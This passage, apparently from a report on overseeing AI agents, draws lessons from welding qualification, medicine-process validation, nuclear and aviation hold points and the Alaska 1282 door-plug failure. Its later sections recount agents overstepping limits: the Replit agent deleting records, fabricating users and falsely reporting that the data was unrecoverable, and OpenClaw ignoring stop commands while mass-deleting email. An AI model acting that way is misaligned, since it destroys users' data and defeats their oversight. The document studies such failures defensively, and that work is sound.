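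The law required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and the official guidance, Approved Document B, gave designers more specific criteria. One was "Class 0", a rating that depends mainly on how a product's surface behaves in a fire, so it was a poor measure of the safety of a panel with a plastic core behind thin aluminium. The guidance also restricted "filler material" in the walls of tall buildings without making clear whether this included the core, so a designer could follow one reading of it and still design a wall that broke the law.

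The council's building control officers could have caught the problem, but the inquiry found that they issued a completion certificate without properly examining the design or the choice of materials. The client also missed a warning that it could have understood. Its fire engineers, Exova, had written that the refurbishment would not make external fire spread worse, but that a later version of their report would confirm this. Exova never produced that version, and nobody insisted on it.

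Since then, the government has made some criteria easier to apply. In 2018 it banned combustible materials from the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres in England, which leaves less room for argument than the word "adequately". *The Building Safety Regime* (Marler, 2026) reports that, under an updated Approved Document B that took effect on 30 September 2026, blocks over that height should have more than one staircase. The Building Safety Act 2022 also created a new regulator, which by July 2026 had assessed about 2,000 of some 15,000 existing high-rises. Of those assessed, 66 per cent had failed.

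Much of the reform is unfinished. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* lists 30 of 61 recommendations as complete, but only 9 of the 28 for the construction industry. The inquiry wanted every section of the guidance to include a warning that following it does not guarantee compliance with the law, and wanted certificates to include the test results behind them. The government lists both as in progress, along with legal recognition of fire engineering as a profession. It rejected having the construction regulator issue product certificates, because of the conflict of interest this would create, and proposed stricter oversight of the existing certifiers instead. In November 2026, Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* described responses to the product proposals as still under consideration.

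The government also corrected an earlier statement in which it wrongly said that developers of high-risk buildings already had to submit a fire safety strategy with their building control applications. Police have sent prosecutors a file on the housing ministry (MHCLG), according to a ministry statement.

### What the manager can write herself

The clinic manager can write a requirement herself when it describes an outcome she would recognise. For other requirements, she needs a standard or an expert, although she can sometimes check the work against the requirement once she has it.

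| Requirement | Who can write it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients cannot book the same slot | Manager | Manager |
| The bookkeeper can see invoices but not diagnoses | Manager | Manager in ordinary use; a security tester for attempts to get around it |
| A server failure loses no more than one day's bookings | Manager | Manager, using the engineer's restore test |
| The latest backup restores on a clean machine with no connection to the old server | Engineer | Manager |
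| An uploaded file cannot run code on the server | Published standard | Security tester |

Some requirements need both the manager's knowledge of the clinic and an expert's technical knowledge. The manager knows that the clinic could cope with losing a day's bookings but not a month's, and an engineer can turn that into a backup schedule. She can also help choose among the OWASP standard's three levels of strictness by explaining what records the clinic keeps and who might want them, but she should have an expert confirm the choice. Otherwise the system might pass every check at a level too low for medical records, just as a crane girder with a 0.8 mm groove would pass if the inspector used the limit for an office frame.

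## Qualifying the procedure and the worker in advance

An inspector can measure a groove along the edge of a weld, but testing whether the steel beside it has turned brittle would ruin the weld. Welding shops therefore do those tests beforehand, on sample plates. They use the samples to prove that a procedure produces sound welds and that each welder can follow it. After that, nobody may change an important setting without a new trial. The American Institute of Steel Construction's *Welding Procedure Specification (WPS)* describes controlling the settings and testing the welders as the industry's way of making welded structures reliable.

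### From trial weld to written procedure

Section IX of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler and pressure vessel code is one widely used set of rules. The shop's welding engineer drafts a procedure that specifies details such as the steel, the electrode and the temperature of the plates before welding. A competent welder follows the draft to join two sample plates while someone records the settings. ASME's *Form QW-483 Suggested Format for Procedure Qualification Records (PQR)* (2019) has spaces for the actual current, voltage and travel speed, which may differ from the planned ones.

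A laboratory then cuts the joined plates into strips. For plates 10 mm thick, ASME (2019) requires the laboratory to pull two strips until they break and to bend four others. If the strips pass, the engineer writes the final procedure, which comes last because its limits depend on the data from the trial (Valve Magazine). The shop can hire someone else to test the strips, but it has to supervise the trial weld itself, according to *Administrative Requirements for Welding Qualifications to Section IX*.

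Each welder also has to pass a test by welding a sample, which an examiner inspects and then bends. *Welding procedure*, by the British welding research organisation TWI, explains that a pass generally qualifies the welder for the conditions of the test and for any joint the standard treats as easier. Under the European rules it describes, someone confirms every six months that the welder is still doing such work successfully. Usually, the welder also takes a new test every three years, or an examiner tests two of their recent welds every two years.

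The procedure and the welder need separate tests because a change in the job can require a new test for one but not the other. In manual arc welding, a procedure proven on plates lying flat also covers overhead work, but a welder who has passed only in the flat position is not allowed to weld overhead, where molten metal tends to sag.

### Which changes require a new trial

A setting is an essential variable if changing it beyond a stated limit voids the qualification. One example is preheat, the temperature of the plates just before welding. Warm plates cool more slowly, which helps keep the steel from becoming hard and brittle. For the common arc-welding processes, ASME allows the preheat to be up to 55°C lower than in the trial. If the sample plates were at 150°C, the shop may weld at 95°C, but at 90°C it needs a new trial.

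Thickness is another essential variable. A trial on 10 mm plates normally covers plates from 1.5 to 20 mm. The type of metal matters too. For some processes, a shop that has proven a procedure on each of two metals must run another trial before joining one to the other.

Other settings, such as the shape of the groove between the plates, are nonessential, and the engineer can change them by amending the document. A few settings, such as heat input (the heat that goes into each length of weld), become essential only when the weld has to resist cracking under a sudden blow.

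ASME was stricter in 1941, when any change to a listed variable required a new qualification. CASTI, which publishes a guidebook to Section IX, quotes an original committee member who called that code perfect except that controlling minor changes was "not practical nor enforceable". ASME introduced nonessential variables in 1974, and the latest edition still has them, according to a checklist from hsk-welding solutions (2025).

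### Why nobody can test quality into a medicine

Medicine manufacturers have a similar problem, because testing a vial for contamination uses it up. Suppose one vial in a thousand is contaminated. A laboratory that tests 20 vials has about a 2 per cent chance of finding a bad one, and a laboratory that tests 500 has about a 40 per cent chance. This is why the industry works on the principle that you cannot test quality into a product.

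Manufacturers instead validate the process. Engineers identify the conditions that affect the medicine, such as the temperature and duration of sterilisation, and set a range for each. The factory then makes several batches under normal working conditions, sampling more than usual, to show that it can stay within those ranges and get a consistent product. Three consecutive batches are generally acceptable under Annex 15 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Afterwards, staff keep watching the results for drift and assess any change to the equipment, ingredients or method before making it. In November 2025, inspectors adopted a paper outlining a revision of Annex 15, according to the Irish medicines regulator (HPRA, 2026).

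### A trial for an AI agent

Qualifying an AI agent means qualifying a specific model version together with its instructions, its tools, the data it works on and the type of task. A welding shop can prove a procedure with one welder and then give it to another. It would be risky to reuse an agent's instructions with a different model in the same way, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

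Qualification is most useful for recurring work. The clinic needs its booking system built only once, but staff will keep asking for changes, such as a new reminder message or a report for the bookkeeper. Before the agent is allowed to change the live system, an engineer could make a copy with invented patients and write 30 test requests like the ones staff will make. A few would contain traps. For example, an agent asked to move the backups to a new server might leave the encryption key behind, and the quickest way to build an invoice report might show the bookkeeper everyone's diagnoses.

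The agent would carry out each request on a fresh copy, with the instructions and tools it will have in real use. The engineer would then wipe the server and try to rebuild the records, log in as the bookkeeper and look for diagnoses, and upload a malicious file. The engineer can destroy an exact copy of the system the clinic will use, which is an advantage over testing welds, where the sample plate only resembles the real joint.

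The engineer would grade most of the results against criteria written before the trial. The manager can grade the ones she understands, such as whether a reminder goes to the right patient. She can also supervise the trial, as a welding shop must, by recording the agent's model version, instructions, tools and access. She can later check whether any of these has changed without knowing how to program.

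A welding shop needs only a few strips because the same settings produce much the same weld each time. An AI agent may do a task well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, so it needs many more trials. If it fails a share p of tasks at random, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is:

chance of a clean trial = (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails one task in ten has only a 4 per cent chance of completing all 30 requests. But one that fails one task in fifty has a 55 per cent chance, and the manager might still consider that failure rate too high for work on patient records. She would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails less than 1 per cent of the time, and even that assumes the trial tasks are a fair sample of the real ones.

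The clinic's list of essential variables might look like this.

| Change | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Repeats the whole trial |
| New wording in the agent's standing instructions | Repeats the whole trial unless the engineer can justify skipping it |
| A new tool, or access to more of the system | Repeats the trial and adds tasks that use it |
| A new kind of data, such as records from a second clinic | Runs new trials with that data |
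| A new type of task, such as billing insurers | Runs a new trial for that type |
| More requests of a kind already in the trial | Nothing |

A new tool requires the whole trial because tools that work separately may fail together, as the database features did in *SpecBench*. Welding two different metals together needs its own trial for a similar reason.

The table is nearly as strict as ASME's 1941 rule, which shops found unworkable. That strictness may be more practical for software, because a computer can log every change to the instructions and rerun many of the trials overnight. But each new trial will cost money if an engineer has to grade it.

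A small clinic may not be able to afford even the first trial. Some welding shops avoid this cost by using prequalified procedures, which TWI notes the American Welding Society's D1.1 code allows without a trial as long as the shop stays within the stated limits. A medical association could similarly test a combination of model version, instructions and tools for an AI agent, and publish that combination with a list of the tasks it covers. The clinic would have to trust the association's trial, but the manager could check that she was using the same combination.

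### The EU's draft rules for medicine factories

Regulators are trying to fit AI into process validation. The EU's main proposal is *Annex 22*, a draft addition to its guide to good manufacturing practice, published in July 2025. The EU wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. It covers AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

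Much of the draft would be familiar to a welding engineer. An expert in the manufacturing process has to define the acceptance criteria before the test. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory has to know how well its present staff or equipment perform. Developers must not have access to the test data, and the factory must record how many times it has used those data. After any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, the factory must decide whether to test again and fully justify any decision not to.

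The draft applies only to models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and large language models, the kind that power today's AI agents, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other uses, people with adequate qualifications and training would be responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable. The clinic manager could not take on that role for her booking system's code.

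PIC/S would also let a factory test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The factory would then have to monitor how consistently that person performs, and might have to review every output. A non-expert supervisor cannot use this option, because she cannot review the outputs well enough to make up for the reduced testing.

The ban on language models may not last. According to GMP Publishing, many commenters on the draft wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asks experts how the annex could accommodate models whose outputs vary, and whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

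The annex was still a draft in early November 2026. Under their work plan, the inspectors are due to send a final text to the European Commission by the end of the year, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting list early 2027 as the planned publication date.

Some practical problems would remain even if the draft allowed language models. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the draft requires test data the model has never seen, but a language model's user does not know what was in its training data. The draft offers a partial solution, which is to collect the test data after training has finished, as the clinic's engineer would do by writing new requests for the trial. Drapeau also notes that a language model's explanations come after the fact and that its probabilities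 do not measure whether a statement is true. Without such a measure, it is hard to follow the draft's suggestion that a model should mark uncertain cases "undecided".

Requiring identical outputs for identical inputs makes a test repeatable, but it doesn't ensure that the model handles a reworded request correctly. Two members of staff will rarely word a request the same way, and a perfectly repeatable model can answer one person's wording correctly and still get the other's wrong every time.

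### How far a trial result extends

A trial on 10 mm plates can cover a 20 mm plate because metallurgists understand how thickness affects a weld. A weld cools faster on a thicker plate, and the cooling rate affects how brittle the steel becomes. The effect is gradual enough for a committee to set limits with some margin. Welding standards can also rank positions by difficulty, so a welder who passes the test on a pipe fixed at a slant may weld in any ordinary position.

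There is no comparable theory for AI agents. Someone who ran trials only on the memory-safety tasks in Wu and colleagues' security study could not have predicted how much worse the agents did when nobody told them what to withhold. Ranking tasks by difficulty is also unreliable, because Kimi-K3 rebuilt a whole import feature but made it insecure by its choice of a standard component.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a medicine manufacturer that used a tool to classify the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal procedure. Quality staff approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, although some should have been high.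 The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool relied on words such as "sterile" and scored events low when those words were missing.

The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. In welding terms, the company has made the site an essential variable, but only after the tool failed at such a site. The clinic's list will probably also grow through failures. ASME has had since 1941 to revise its list, but an AI model may be replaced within months, and the new model may be sensitive to different variables.

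Changes to an essential variable are also harder to detect. A welder can read the electrode's classification on the packet, but the clinic's agent probably runs on a supplier's computers, and the supplier may alter the model or the software around it without telling anyone. The manager can ask for a fixed version and written notice of changes, but she has to take the supplier's word for both. EMA asked its experts how factories could track such changes when an AI system runs in the cloud, so the regulators had no settled answer either.

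### Testing again, often

The clinic might make up for some of this by testing often. A welding shop has to weld, cut and bend new plates for every trial, but the clinic could have the agent repeat ten of the engineer's tasks every month and check the results automatically. The manager would not need to know whether the supplier had changed the model, since she would be measuring its performance directly.

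A monthly test of ten tasks can show the manager that the agent has become much worse, but it will often miss a small decline. Suppose the agent normally fails 2 per cent of tasks. If an update raises that to 30 per cent, the test has a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. If the rate rises only to 5 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent. The test would also give false alarms, because an unchanged agent would fail at least one task in about 18 per cent of months.

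Like hidden tests, the tasks also become less reliable if the engineer keeps adjusting the instructions until the same ten pass. This risk is a good reason for the draft annex's rule that a factory record how often it uses its test data. The engineer would have to write new tasks from time to time, which adds to the work of testing.

There is little direct evidence that frequent re-testing keeps AI agents reliable. Established practice offers some support: welders have to renew their qualifications, and medicine factories keep monitoring a process after validating it. The US and EU medicines agencies' joint principles on AI, issued in January 2026, also call for periodic re-evaluation of models (reported in Russian in pharmapractice.ru's *Регуляторы США и ЕС согласовали правила применения ИИ в разработке лекарств*). These examples show that regulators consider re-testing sensible, but they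 don't show how many faults it catches. At its workshop, EMA was still asking what evidence would show that safeguards keep working after a model changes.

Bhandari's case is closer to direct evidence, because a periodic review found an error that approval of each item had missed. But it is one consultant's account, and the company was reviewing real work, not repeating a trial. Repeating the original trial would have missed the error if every task still came from the sterile site. The clinic manager could do something similar by having an engineer examine a sample of the agent's real changes every few months, much as an examiner tests a welder's recent welds. She could sort the changes by type herself, so that the sample includes the kinds of request nobody thought of when the engineer wrote the trial.

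## Hold points, approvals and limits on access

If an engineer examines a sample of the agent's changes only every few months, some faults will do harm before anyone finds them. When a house is being built, an inspector checks the wiring after the electrician has run the cables but before plasterboard hides them. Several trades therefore specify when a check must happen as strictly as what it must cover.

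### Stopping work on a nuclear site

In nuclear plant construction, a hold point is a stage that work may not go past until a named person has checked the work and released it. A witness point is weaker, because the contractor must tell the inspector when the work will happen but may carry on if the inspector doesn't come.

In the United States, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 sets the basic quality rules for nuclear plants. Under Criterion X, which covers inspection, job documents must show any mandatory hold points, and the crew cannot go past one without the consent of the owner's designated representative. Where inspecting the product is impossible or impractical, the criterion calls for monitoring the methods, equipment and people instead, as with welding.

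For example, once a crew pours a reinforced concrete wall, nobody can see the steel bars inside, so the inspection plan includes a hold point just before the pour. The contractor tells the inspector in advance when the bars will be ready, and the crew stops at that point. The inspector compares the size and spacing of the bars with the drawings. If some are too far apart, the crew moves them and the inspector checks again. The inspector then signs a release for that wall, and the pour can begin.

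The inspector needs to know a lot about reinforced concrete, but the person who turns away the concrete lorry needs no engineering training, because they only have to check whether there is a signed release for this wall. The clinic manager can do the same kind of check for her booking system, as long as somebody else does the inspector's job.

### Required inspections in aviation

US airlines have a similar arrangement for repairs. Under 14 CFR 121.369, an airline's maintenance manual must list its required inspection items, which are jobs that could endanger the aircraft if a mechanic did them badly or used the wrong parts. The manual must also set out how to inspect each one and the limits for passing it.

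Some of the provisions deal with pressure to get the aircraft flying. If an inspector rejects a repair, only the inspection department's supervisors or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance can overrule the decision, so the mechanic's supervisor cannot. If a shift ends during an inspection, the airline needs a procedure to make sure someone completes it before the aircraft returns to service. A companion rule, 14 CFR 121.371, requires a current list of the people authorised to inspect and bars mechanics from inspecting their own work.

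A list like this would help the clinic manager, because an expert would have decided in advance which jobs need a stop. But someone still has to notice when a job is on the list and tell the inspector.

### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet near Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an exit. Four bolts should have kept it from sliding upwards. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. On earlier flights the plug had crept upwards by fractions of an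 inch, which a routine preflight inspection would not have detected.

Workers had removed the bolts in September 2023 at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, so they could open the plug and reach rivets beside it that needed repair. Inspectors had already accepted the plug's installation, so Boeing's procedure required a removal record before anyone disturbed it. The record would have listed the steps for putting everything back and required a quality inspector to sign off on the result. Nobody made one, although an entry in the factory's tracking system noted that any removal would need a record first.

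Someone opened the plug by the morning of 18 September. The most experienced member of the door team, who usually did this job, was on leave that day and the next, and none of the team on duty had ever opened a plug. Someone closed it on the evening of 19 September, after the whole door team, the only people allowed to close it, had gone home. A photograph sent at about 18:39 shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible locations. The NTSB could not establish who opened or closed it.

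One more checkpoint remained, a sign-off before insulation covered the area. The inspector who gave the final signature on 20 September had to verify that all the steps for the rivet repair had signatures, and they did. She told investigators that this did not involve looking at the aircraft. By then the interior panels were already in place over the plug.

The procedure was weak because the inspection depended on the removal record, which depended on whoever opened the plug. Without a record, the paperwork looked as if nobody had touched the plug. Boeing later found records of 62 earlier occasions when staff had opened or removed a plug, so the procedure could work, but a search of records cannot find openings or removals that nobody recorded.

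The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. The instructions for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which a worker needed a record. Boeing had revised them substantially 11 times in ten years, and they were involved in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. New door workers learned on the job, mainly from routine tasks, which did not include opening a door plug.

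The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, had accepted each of the company's attempted fixes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the FAA's audits and records were not good enough to show that the same failure kept returning. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that the FAA keep its surveillance and audit records for more than five years and let its inspectors see them.

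Boeing has since rewritten the instructions, added training, and changed its software so that only people who have completed the training can start a removal record. That should produce better records, but it doesn't stop someone from opening a plug without one. A planned change to the plug itself might help, by adding devices that prevent workers from fitting the interior panels unless the devices are engaged, and by tying the bolts to lanyards so that a loose bolt hangs in plain view. In May 2025, Boeing was still preparing the design for certification.

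### Hold points for an agent

This suggests the clinic shouldn't rely on the agent to announce that it has reached a hold point. If the agent must ask before changing the live system but has a password that lets it make the change anyway, the manager is in the same position as Boeing's inspector. It is safer to give the agent no such password and have someone else carry out the release.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent run. Several put their effort in earlier, for instance by splitting a job into small tasks that they could test separately. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete,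 and another experimented in a sandbox, an environment closed off from everything else.

The clinic could stop its agent at similar stages.

| Stage | Condition for going on | What the manager can check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | She has approved a written plan | Whether it covers what the clinic needs |
| Building | The agent works on a private copy with invented patients | Whether she recognises any of the patients |
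| Use of real records | An engineer has granted access for one task, with an end date | Whether the date has passed |
| Release | A tester has signed for this version | Whether the signature and version number match |
| First weeks of use | The old version is ready to return | Whether staff have practised going back to it |

Approving the plan protects the manager less than the other stages do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that even the experienced developers tended to treat a sensible plan as proof of sensible work, because they assumed the agent had followed it. The manager could approve "encrypt the backups and store them nightly" and still end up with the key on the wrong server. Her approval is more useful for the parts of the plan she understands, such as whether the agent intends to merge patients who share a name and a date of birth.

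Returning to the old version needs testing too. Suppose the clinic releases a new version on Monday and goes back to the old one on Wednesday. If the engineer restores Sunday's database, the appointments booked since the release will disappear. The manager can discover this in a rehearsal by booking an appointment for an invented patient after the release and checking whether it is still there after the return to the old version.

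### Why limits on access take less knowledge

The manager can decide whether the agent may delete patient records even if she doesn't understand its code well enough to judge whether it is correct, because she mostly has to know what the clinic would do without the records.

*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a cheat sheet for security managers, sorts an agent's actions into five classes: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Writing covers changes the agent can undo on its own, while deleting covers removing things you can recover only from a backup, if at all. The cheat sheet advises requiring approval for any action that could do wide damage or has no quick undo, "however sure the AI sounds". It also suggests replacing irreversible actions with reversible ones, such as disabling an unused firewall rule instead of deleting it. Similarly, the clinic's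 agent could move old patient records to an archive it cannot empty.

Eisele (2026), in *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, starts from a repair to a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and argues that seeing a change work is not enough reason to trust the agent that made it. He bases the decision about how much authority to delegate on what you know about the task, how far the damage from a mistake could spread (the "blast radius"), how you could recover, and who else relies on the system. He arranges this decision as a simple quadrant.

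In the clinic, a change to the wording of appointment reminders would probably score well. The manager can judge the text, a bad message is easy to replace before it goes out, and a clumsy one would harm few people. Moving the backups would score badly on almost every criterion. The manager knows little about the task, every patient relies on the records, and a mistake could destroy the clinic's means of recovering them. She could let the agent change the reminders on its own but not move the backups without an engineer.

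She can answer some of Eisele's questions better than an engineer could, since she knows who depends on the system and how long the clinic could manage on paper. The blast radius is harder for her to judge, because she may not know that the reminders and the bookings share a database, so a fault in one could lock the other. An engineer has to map these dependencies for her once and update the map when the system changes.

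Something other than the agent also needs to enforce the limits. The manager can ask the engineer to try deleting an invented patient's record with the agent's own account while she watches, to check that the attempt fails. She should ask for this test again after any change to the settings. Some of the developers in the interviews had kept the default settings or used an agent that another team had set up, and several felt they had little control over what the agent did.

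Restricting the agent does not make its work safe, however. An agent that works on a private copy can still write code that exposes diagnoses once the clinic starts using that code. The blog post *Remediation* points out that even an agent that can only read may do harm, because people may act on wrong information. If the clinic's agent wrongly reports that a patient has no allergies and a doctor prescribes a drug based on that report, restoring a database will not undo the prescription.

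### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur and investor Jason Lemkin was building a prototype on top of a database of business contacts, using an AI agent from the software company Replit. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells the case from an account in Fortune. Lemkin had set limits and written the important ones in capital letters. For eight days the agent performed well enough. On the ninth it deleted 1,206 records of executives, created four thousand fake user records, and told him that the lost data could not be recovered, although it could. (False reports by agents come up again later.)

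Lemkin's limits were instructions, which an agent may or may not follow. Had the agent worked on a copy, or with an account that could not delete records, it would have mattered much less whether it obeyed his instructions in capital letters. In another example, from Huang, a researcher at Meta asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. The agent lost that instruction from its memory and began deleting messages in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it stopped only when she shut down the process by hand.

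Huang focuses on why the systems around these agents did not stop them. A user requests a task, the agent carries it out as a series of small operations, and the user bears the consequences. In the Replit case, each step looked plausible and none triggered a hard stop. Asking for permission at every step might not have solved this, because a record could contain 47 approvals and still not show what the approved steps led to.

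It is easy to see how this could happen in the clinic. The server is running out of space, and the agent asks the manager to approve four steps:

1. Compress the old backups into a smaller file.
2. Delete the uncompressed originals.
3. Move the compressed file to the temporary folder while tidying up.
4. Empty the temporary folder.

A good administrator might make any one of these requests, and the manager could look up each one and find that it was normal practice. Together, they destroy every old backup. An engineer would probably see the danger at the fourth step by remembering the third. The manager might not, particularly if the requests arrived on different days with twenty others between them.

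She has a better chance if she checks the outcome. Before the clean-up, she could write down that the clinic has 90 nightly backups and must still have 90 afterwards. Someone could then count them before anything becomes permanent. Lemkin could have required the same number of executive records at the end of each day. A count will not catch corrupted or invented records, so she should also open a few whose contents she knows. She can do both checks without understanding any of the four steps.

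### When people approve too often

Approval fatigue makes a long series of requests even less safe. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that constantly approving requests leads to habit, tiredness and superficial consent. They draw on experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people sometimes accepted a computer's recommendation because checking it took more effort than relying on it. They interpret that research as showing that an interruption helps only if it makes the person think.

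In interviews, developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that each time they asked the agent to fix something, they had to review the code again because the agent might have changed other parts too. Many skimmed the agent's summaries or looked only at test results. One still read and approved every line of important code, but he was an experienced programmer. Even programmers deferred to the agent on unfamiliar code, as one did with a software library he had never used. Fatigue could explain these shortcuts, but the study did not measure it, nor did it track how many requests people approved or how their attention changed over a day.

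A high approval rate would not prove it either. Suppose the clinic's agent makes 200 requests a week and two of them would do harm. A perfect supervisor would approve 99 per cent, and one who clicked "yes" without reading would approve 100 per cent. To tell them apart, you need to know what happened to the two harmful requests. For that reason, it is sensible to have someone recheck a sample of approvals, as the security cheat sheet recommends. (Seeded faults, which come later, would be a stricter test.)

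### Fewer approvals, in better places

The usual advice is to ask people for approval less often and choose the moments more carefully. Shi and DiFranzo propose putting checkpoints before actions that are important and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where the action affects people other than the user. A request for approval comes too late if the agent has already paid the invoice or sent the message. *Decide where human judgment stays*, from the software company GitLab, similarly recommends sorting steps by their stakes and reversibility, and letting the agent run where its output can be checked and mistakes are easy to undo.

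If the manager spent ten seconds on each of the clinic's 200 weekly requests, she would need about 33 minutes. If only ten of the 200 could do lasting damage, she could use the same time to spend more than three minutes on each of those, checking the number of records, ringing the engineer, or asking what the agent will do next. But this depends on sorting the requests correctly. If one of the two harmful requests is among the 190 that go through automatically, nobody will look at it. "Empty the temporary folder" could easily end up in that group.

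More time also does little to help someone who doesn't know what to look for. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people checking a web-browsing agent had few answers to judge but still accepted many wrong ones. The approvals the manager keeps should therefore depend on a condition she can check, such as a tester's signature or a successful restore. Approvals that depend only on technical judgment should go to someone with the relevant expertise.

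Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a stricter rule, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. They would delegate a task only if someone can verify its outcome, and would otherwise divide it into smaller parts until someone can. Irreversible actions would either stop at once or go to a person. The clinic could follow much of this, but the manager will never be able to verify every part of a secure booking system, however small the parts, so some will always need a tester.

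This advice is plausible and the incidents support it, but the incidents do not show how much harm better-placed approvals prevent. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, to see which controls they described. Of these, 40 were clear about which tools an agent could use, and 37 were clear about the records of what it did. Only 6 were clear about where the checkpoints were, and only 2 explained how to recover from a mistake. They chose the documents for their detail, and a company may have controls that it does not publish. Still, a buyer such as the clinic manager would find it hard to compare products on the controls she most needs. She would have to ask the supplier where the agent stops and then watch it to confirm that it does.

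To measure the effect, she could record for a few months how many requests she received, how many she refused, and how many approved changes the clinic later had to undo. The cheat sheet suggests setting a threshold in advance, such as reconsidering how much freedom the agent has if people have to undo two of its actions in a quarter. With so few events, she could not prove that a new arrangement was better, but she might notice if the same kind of change kept going wrong.

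People must still observe the stops she chooses when they are busy. GitLab's *Working with agents* warns that people tend to let reviews lapse under time pressure when the workflow does not require them. The manager will also take holidays, as Boeing's most experienced door worker did. The cheat sheet advises naming a substitute for every approval and someone who can undo a wrong action. If the manager and her substitute are both away, the release should wait until one of them returns.

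## Independent review and shared blind spots

An independent review is a check by a person or system that did not do the work and does not depend on whoever did. When a release requires a tester's signature, its safety depends on the quality of the test. The signature may mean little if the tester works for the company that supplied the agent, or just asks the AI model that wrote the code whether the code is secure. A reviewer can depend on a worker in several ways, and a rule that removes one kind of dependence often leaves the others.

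### Four kinds of independence

The most basic requirement is that the reviewer did not do the work, for the same reason that an agent should not write its own tests.

Reviewers also should not report to or be paid by the worker. If the booking system's supplier hires the security tester, the tester has a reason to keep the supplier happy.

It can also help if the reviewer has not seen the worker's reasoning. If an agent tells the reviewer that it encrypted the backups and stored the key safely, the reviewer may examine the encryption closely and never look for the key. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an automated research system that tries to prevent this. The working agent gives the reviewer only an objective and the locations of the files, so that the reviewer assesses the files directly rather than the agent's summary of them.

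Finally, the reviewer can use a different method. Two people who read the backup code may both overlook the key, but someone who tries to rebuild the records on a clean machine will find the problem even if the code looks right to them.

US rules for nuclear plants and airlines are strict about who did the work and looser about the rest.

| Independence | Nuclear plants (Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50) | Airline maintenance (14 CFR Part 121) |
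|---|---|---|
| The reviewer did not do the work | Required for inspections and design checks | Required for the listed inspections |
| The reviewer does not report to the worker or take their money | Partly: quality staff need enough freedom from cost and schedule pressure, but may work for the same company | Partly: inspectors belong to a separate unit, but the airline pays both |
| The reviewer has not seen the worker's reasoning | Not required | Not required |
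| The reviewer uses a different method | Optional: a design checker may review the design, calculate it another way or run a test | Not required |

Under both sets of rules, the inspector can hear the worker's explanation. This probably matters little on a building site, where the inspector checks the steel bars against a drawing that stays the same whatever the crew says. A reviewer of an agent's code often has nothing equivalent to check against, so the agent's explanation is likely to influence the reviewer more.

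### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where many factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator in 473 plants. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from outside the audit firms then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

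Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of that reduction came from the plants that had polluted the most.

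Some audit firms worked in both groups of plants and reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so they evidently already knew how to take a correct reading. But because the researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

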